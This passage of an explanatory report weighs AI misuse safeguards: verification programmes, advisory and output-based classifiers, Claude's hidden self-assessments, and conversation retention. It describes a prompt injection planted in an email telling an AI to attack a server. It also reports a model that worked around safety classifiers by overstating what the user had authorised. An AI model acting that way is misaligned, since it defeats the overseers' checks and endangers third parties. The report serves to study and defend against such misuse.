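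A person's employer can also count against them, as the link to a military research institute did in the chikungunya case. According to Salon's *Anthropic says it blocked use of bad actors developing bioweapons* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that similar research could lead to better vaccines. A vaccine company could therefore have submitted much the same text and deserved a different answer.

People outside these programmes may benefit from a milder form of the same idea. Anthropic says it is "factoring in a range of account trust signals" to reduce mistaken blocks on Opus 5 and 5.5, but it doesn't name the signals or say how much they count. In principle, they let the system treat identical requests from two accounts differently without asking anyone for documents. But users can't see or correct a signal that counts against them, and someone who steals a trusted account will be trusted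 too.

### What a verified user's mailbox can still contain

Verification covers a person or an organisation, but not the text that other people send them. Suppose an incident responder with Defense Access connects her mailbox to Claude and asks it to sort this week's suspicious emails. Attackers wrote many of them, and one contains a planted instruction telling any AI model to attack a server. Anthropic's approval of the responder gives no information about the person who wrote that instruction.

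Her approval could even make the planted instruction more dangerous, because a misuse classifier that would block the action for an ordinary user may allow it for an account with permission to do such work. Developers therefore need to keep prompt-injection detectors at full strength when they loosen misuse classifiers. The main model's own resistance to injection also helps. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside prompt-injection test by Gray Swan, but some attacks may still succeed.

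Verification also doesn't establish whether a particular job is authorised. A testing firm with Red Team Access may have permission to attack one client's servers but not another's. Anthropic's rules forbid testing anything without permission, but the classifier can't use them to determine which servers the firm's contract covers. A list of approved targets, supplied in advance and kept outside the conversation, would provide some of this information.

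Permission may also fail to reach someone who needs it. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that a developer grant applies only to the workspaces an administrator chooses. If a company assigns its grant only to its security team's workspace, a colleague in another workspace who opens the same break-in report still gets the ordinary classifiers. This restriction is inconvenient, but it limits the damage if someone steals an account elsewhere in the company.

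### Passing the warning to the main model

A classifier can give its verdict to the main model as advice instead of enforcing it. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, built a system that labels a request as harmless or harmful and writes a short explanation. If there is something to warn about, software puts the advice in front of the request:

*x′* = [label; explanation] + *x*

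Here *x* is the original request and *x′* is what the main model receives. For the pharmacy employee, the advice might be that an attachment describes how a pesticide poisons people. The main model could then summarise the paper and leave out the doses. Although the advice adds no new fact about her, it leaves the decision to a model that can consider her instruction and the rest of the email, and that can choose something between a full answer and a refusal.

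To train the adviser, called GuardAdvisor, Huang and colleagues collected more than 208,000 examples from over 55 public datasets, and a language model wrote an explanation for each. Ordinary training on these made the adviser too cautious, so they added a second stage that rewarded it only when the label was right and the explanation agreed with it. They then compared it with existing classifiers on 8,774 test examples:

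| Classifier | Harmless examples judged correctly | Harmful examples judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.1% | 96.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 64.4% | 94.2% |
| WildGuard | 91.7% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4o, used as an adviser | 95.4% | 87.4% |
| GuardAdvisor | 95.1% | 86.0% |

GuardAdvisor raises far fewer false alarms than the Llama Guard models, but it misses about 14% of harmful requests, compared with 4% for Llama Guard 3. Huang and colleagues also report that answers improved when the main model received the advice, and that the adviser added only 2–10% to response times at realistic rates of harmful requests. The design sends the user's request to the adviser, so these results don't show how well it would handle thirty emails and an attachment.

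The main objection is that an attacker can mislead the main model, which is one reason developers use separate classifiers at all. Suppose a classifier misses 14% of harmful requests, and the main model would comply with 20% of harmful requests without a warning and 5% with one (the last two figures are invented). If the classifier blocks what it flags, harmful answers result from 0.14 × 0.20, or 2.8% of harmful requests. If it only gives advice, the total is

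0.14 × 0.20 + 0.86 × 0.05 = 7.1%.

Advice can never do better than blocking on this measure, because it adds a second way for a harmful answer to get through. Advice can still be the better choice when a false alarm is nearly as bad as a miss, as with most everyday questions about health or programming. For biological weapons, the extra 4.3 percentage points would be hard to justify.

Greater capability doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. Internal monitoring also caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A model that makes these mistakes might also explain away a warning.

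### Judging the answer instead of the request

A guardrail can ignore how alarming a request looks and act only if the answer is going to be harmful. Anthropic's exchange classifier partly does this by scoring the answer alongside the input, though the input alone can still trigger a flag. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) goes further with OutGuard, a system for models that read both images and text.

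Li and Zhan observe that a harmful request often gets a harmless answer, such as a refusal or a warning that explains the law. If a classifier judges only the input, it blocks these answers along with the dangerous ones. Li and Zhan divide conversations into four groups: harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refuses, harmful requests that it answers with a warning, and harmful requests that get a harmful answer. They train OutGuard to flag only the last group.

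OutGuard uses the main model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does. At each layer, a small classifier gives every token a weight and adds up the weighted activations:

*z* = *a₁h₁* + *a₂h₂* + … + *aₙhₙ*

*hᵢ* is the list of activations for token *i*, and *aᵢ* is its weight, which training makes larger for tokens that suggest harm. The weighting matters because a harmful answer usually contains many harmless words. The layer's classifier turns *z* into a verdict. Li and Zhan keep only the layers whose classifiers do well on separate validation examples, and those classifiers make the final decision by majority vote.

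They report that OutGuard detects harmful content about as well as existing guardrails while greatly reducing unnecessary refusals, including when attackers use jailbreaks. In one test, they added a generated picture to each of the short, alarming but harmless questions from XSTest. Existing guardrails made LLaVA 1.6, an open model, refuse many more of these. But Schwarz's results showed that a good score on XSTest is weak evidence of how well a guardrail handles specialists' work.

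Li and Zhan describe OutGuard as finishing its check before the answer appears, but they define its input as the activations for the answer's tokens. The model therefore has to generate at least some of the answer before OutGuard can check it. An app that shows words as the model generates them would have to hold some back or risk showing part of a harmful answer.

Judging the answer should work well for the pharmacy employee, because a summary of a toxicology paper needn't contain anything dangerous. It helps the penetration tester much less, because she and an intruder both want working attack code, so the answers are as alike as the requests. An attacker may also disguise the answer, for example with coded language. OutGuard would catch this only if the harmful meaning still shows in the activations, which come from the same model the attacker has just manipulated.

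### Claude's review of its own conversations

Claude writes a hidden self-assessment straight after many of its answers. This assessment draws on more context than an input classifier has, because it covers the whole conversation, including what Claude wrote. Business Today reports that an assessment can record the kind of harm, the reason for concern, how urgent the case is, and whether Claude refused. Anthropic runs the self-assessment on every model released since Fable 5.

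The check takes little extra computing power because Claude has already processed the conversation. Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a report in a Bangladeshi newspaper, gives figures of about ten extra tokens per check and less than 2% more computing power overall. On Fable 5, the assessments caught 78% of the conversations that a more compute-intensive classifier had flagged, including 94% of the high-priority ones. Claude also detected 90% of cases involving some kinds of fraud and cyberattack that Anthropic had left out of the training examples, which suggests that the method isn't limited to a fixed list of threats.

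These are Anthropic's own figures. Because harmful conversations are rare, most flags could be mistaken even at the reported false positive rate of 1%. The priority rating may therefore matter more than the flag, since reviewers can use it to decide where to start.

Reviewing conversations after the model has answered works best against misuse that takes many attempts. If each harmful conversation has a 78% chance of being flagged and the chances are independent, an attacker has about a 1% chance of getting through three conversations unnoticed (0.22³). But an attacker who finds a disguise that works will probably use it again, so one miss makes the next more likely. In August 2026 the assessments identified more than 100,000 incidents of child sexual exploitation linked to a single customer, and Anthropic reported them to law enforcement.

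Blocking is still necessary when a single answer could do serious harm, because a later flag can't undo the damage. As with advice to the main model, a user who has persuaded Claude that a request is harmless may have swayed the assessment too, and Anthropic acknowledges that the system may miss people who try to get around it. But a mistaken flag doesn't interrupt anyone's work, so Anthropic can look for a much wider range of harms than it could block.

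Later review also needs records, so exempting users from blocking is much safer if the system keeps recording what they do. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an internal setting that turned off blocking for contractors also turned off the logging of flagged traffic, so finding the affected conversations meant going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every human message from the period, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Anthropic concluded that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors and used this access.

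### Keeping conversations for 30 days

An attacker can split a task into requests that each look ordinary, then send them from different accounts over several weeks. No check on a single conversation can find this pattern. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, in June 2026, it therefore introduced a rule that all traffic on Mythos-class models would be kept for 30 days, even if it came through another company's cloud. Paying customers could opt out with earlier models such as Opus and Sonnet, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*.

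The records add the order of events and the links between accounts. In the chikungunya case, the user turned to less restricted models after a refusal, which revealed more about the request than its wording did. That request came before the 30-day rule, so the case shows what records can reveal, but not that the rule was necessary. Anthropic also wants to use the records to detect stolen passwords, because a thief's requests may look normal until someone compares them with the real customer's habits. It says the records will also help reduce false positives.

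Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data or use it for anything except safety. It logs every time a person looks at the data and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. Business Today reports that Anthropic may keep flagged conversations longer for investigation. If a classifier flags a conversation by mistake, the user could lose some privacy as well as get a worse answer.

The loss of privacy extends to people who have never used Claude, and a retention rule covers more of their writing when a classifier screens more context. If the pharmacy employee ran her weekly summary on Fable 5.2 under the default rule, Anthropic would hold about 130 emails at any time, along with attachments. The doctor who sent the toxicology paper, the suppliers and any patients named in the messages didn't agree to this and probably don't know about it. She can't ask thirty senders for permission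 before each summary.

Companies also had legal worries. Some hold privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports that only certain people may see. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become "adjacent concepts". A court or an agency might ask for text the provider has stored, but can't get a copy once the provider has deleted it.

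### Moving the records to the customer's own cloud

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a customer can keep the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse recent traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords and send any flags to the customer, whose staff review them. No Anthropic employee needs to read the text.

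Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a group representing large banks helped decide who holds the data and the keys, and when a person may look at the data. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, though customers pay their cloud provider for storage. The Stack mentions a similar OpenAI policy from August.

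This removes much of the privacy risk for third parties. The doctor's email is already on the hospital's systems, so another copy in the hospital's own cloud exposes it to few new people. The hospital's staff can also judge a flag better than Anthropic could, because they can ask the employee what she was doing or look up Thursday's teaching session. None of the other remedies lets a reviewer check so directly why a user did something and whether she was authorized to do it.

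The system is weak when the customer is the one misusing the model. A flag about a stolen password helps an honest bank, but a company planning an attack would receive the warning about its own behaviour. The system therefore depends on Anthropic choosing customers carefully, so the limits of verification apply here too. It also does little for individuals, since the supported products include Claude Code, Claude Enterprise and several cloud platforms but not the consumer app.

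As of November 2026, the 30-day rule still applied by default to Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was not yet generally available. Companies can request access through a form, but Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that filling it in doesn't guarantee access. In the meantime, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with *zero data retention*, which means it doesn't keep their conversations. Eligible members of the cyber programme who already have this arrangement can keep it for Mythos 5.2.

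This exception is in tension with Anthropic's argument that it can't detect the most sophisticated misuse without stored data. Until the new system arrives, some customers have powerful models without that protection, including some with looser cyber safeguards. Anthropic may reasonably consider a bank it knows well a smaller risk than an anonymous account, but the exception then relies on trust in the customer rather than monitoring. Customers who want neither the 30-day rule nor a special arrangement can use Opus 5, a less capable model that is compatible with zero data retention.
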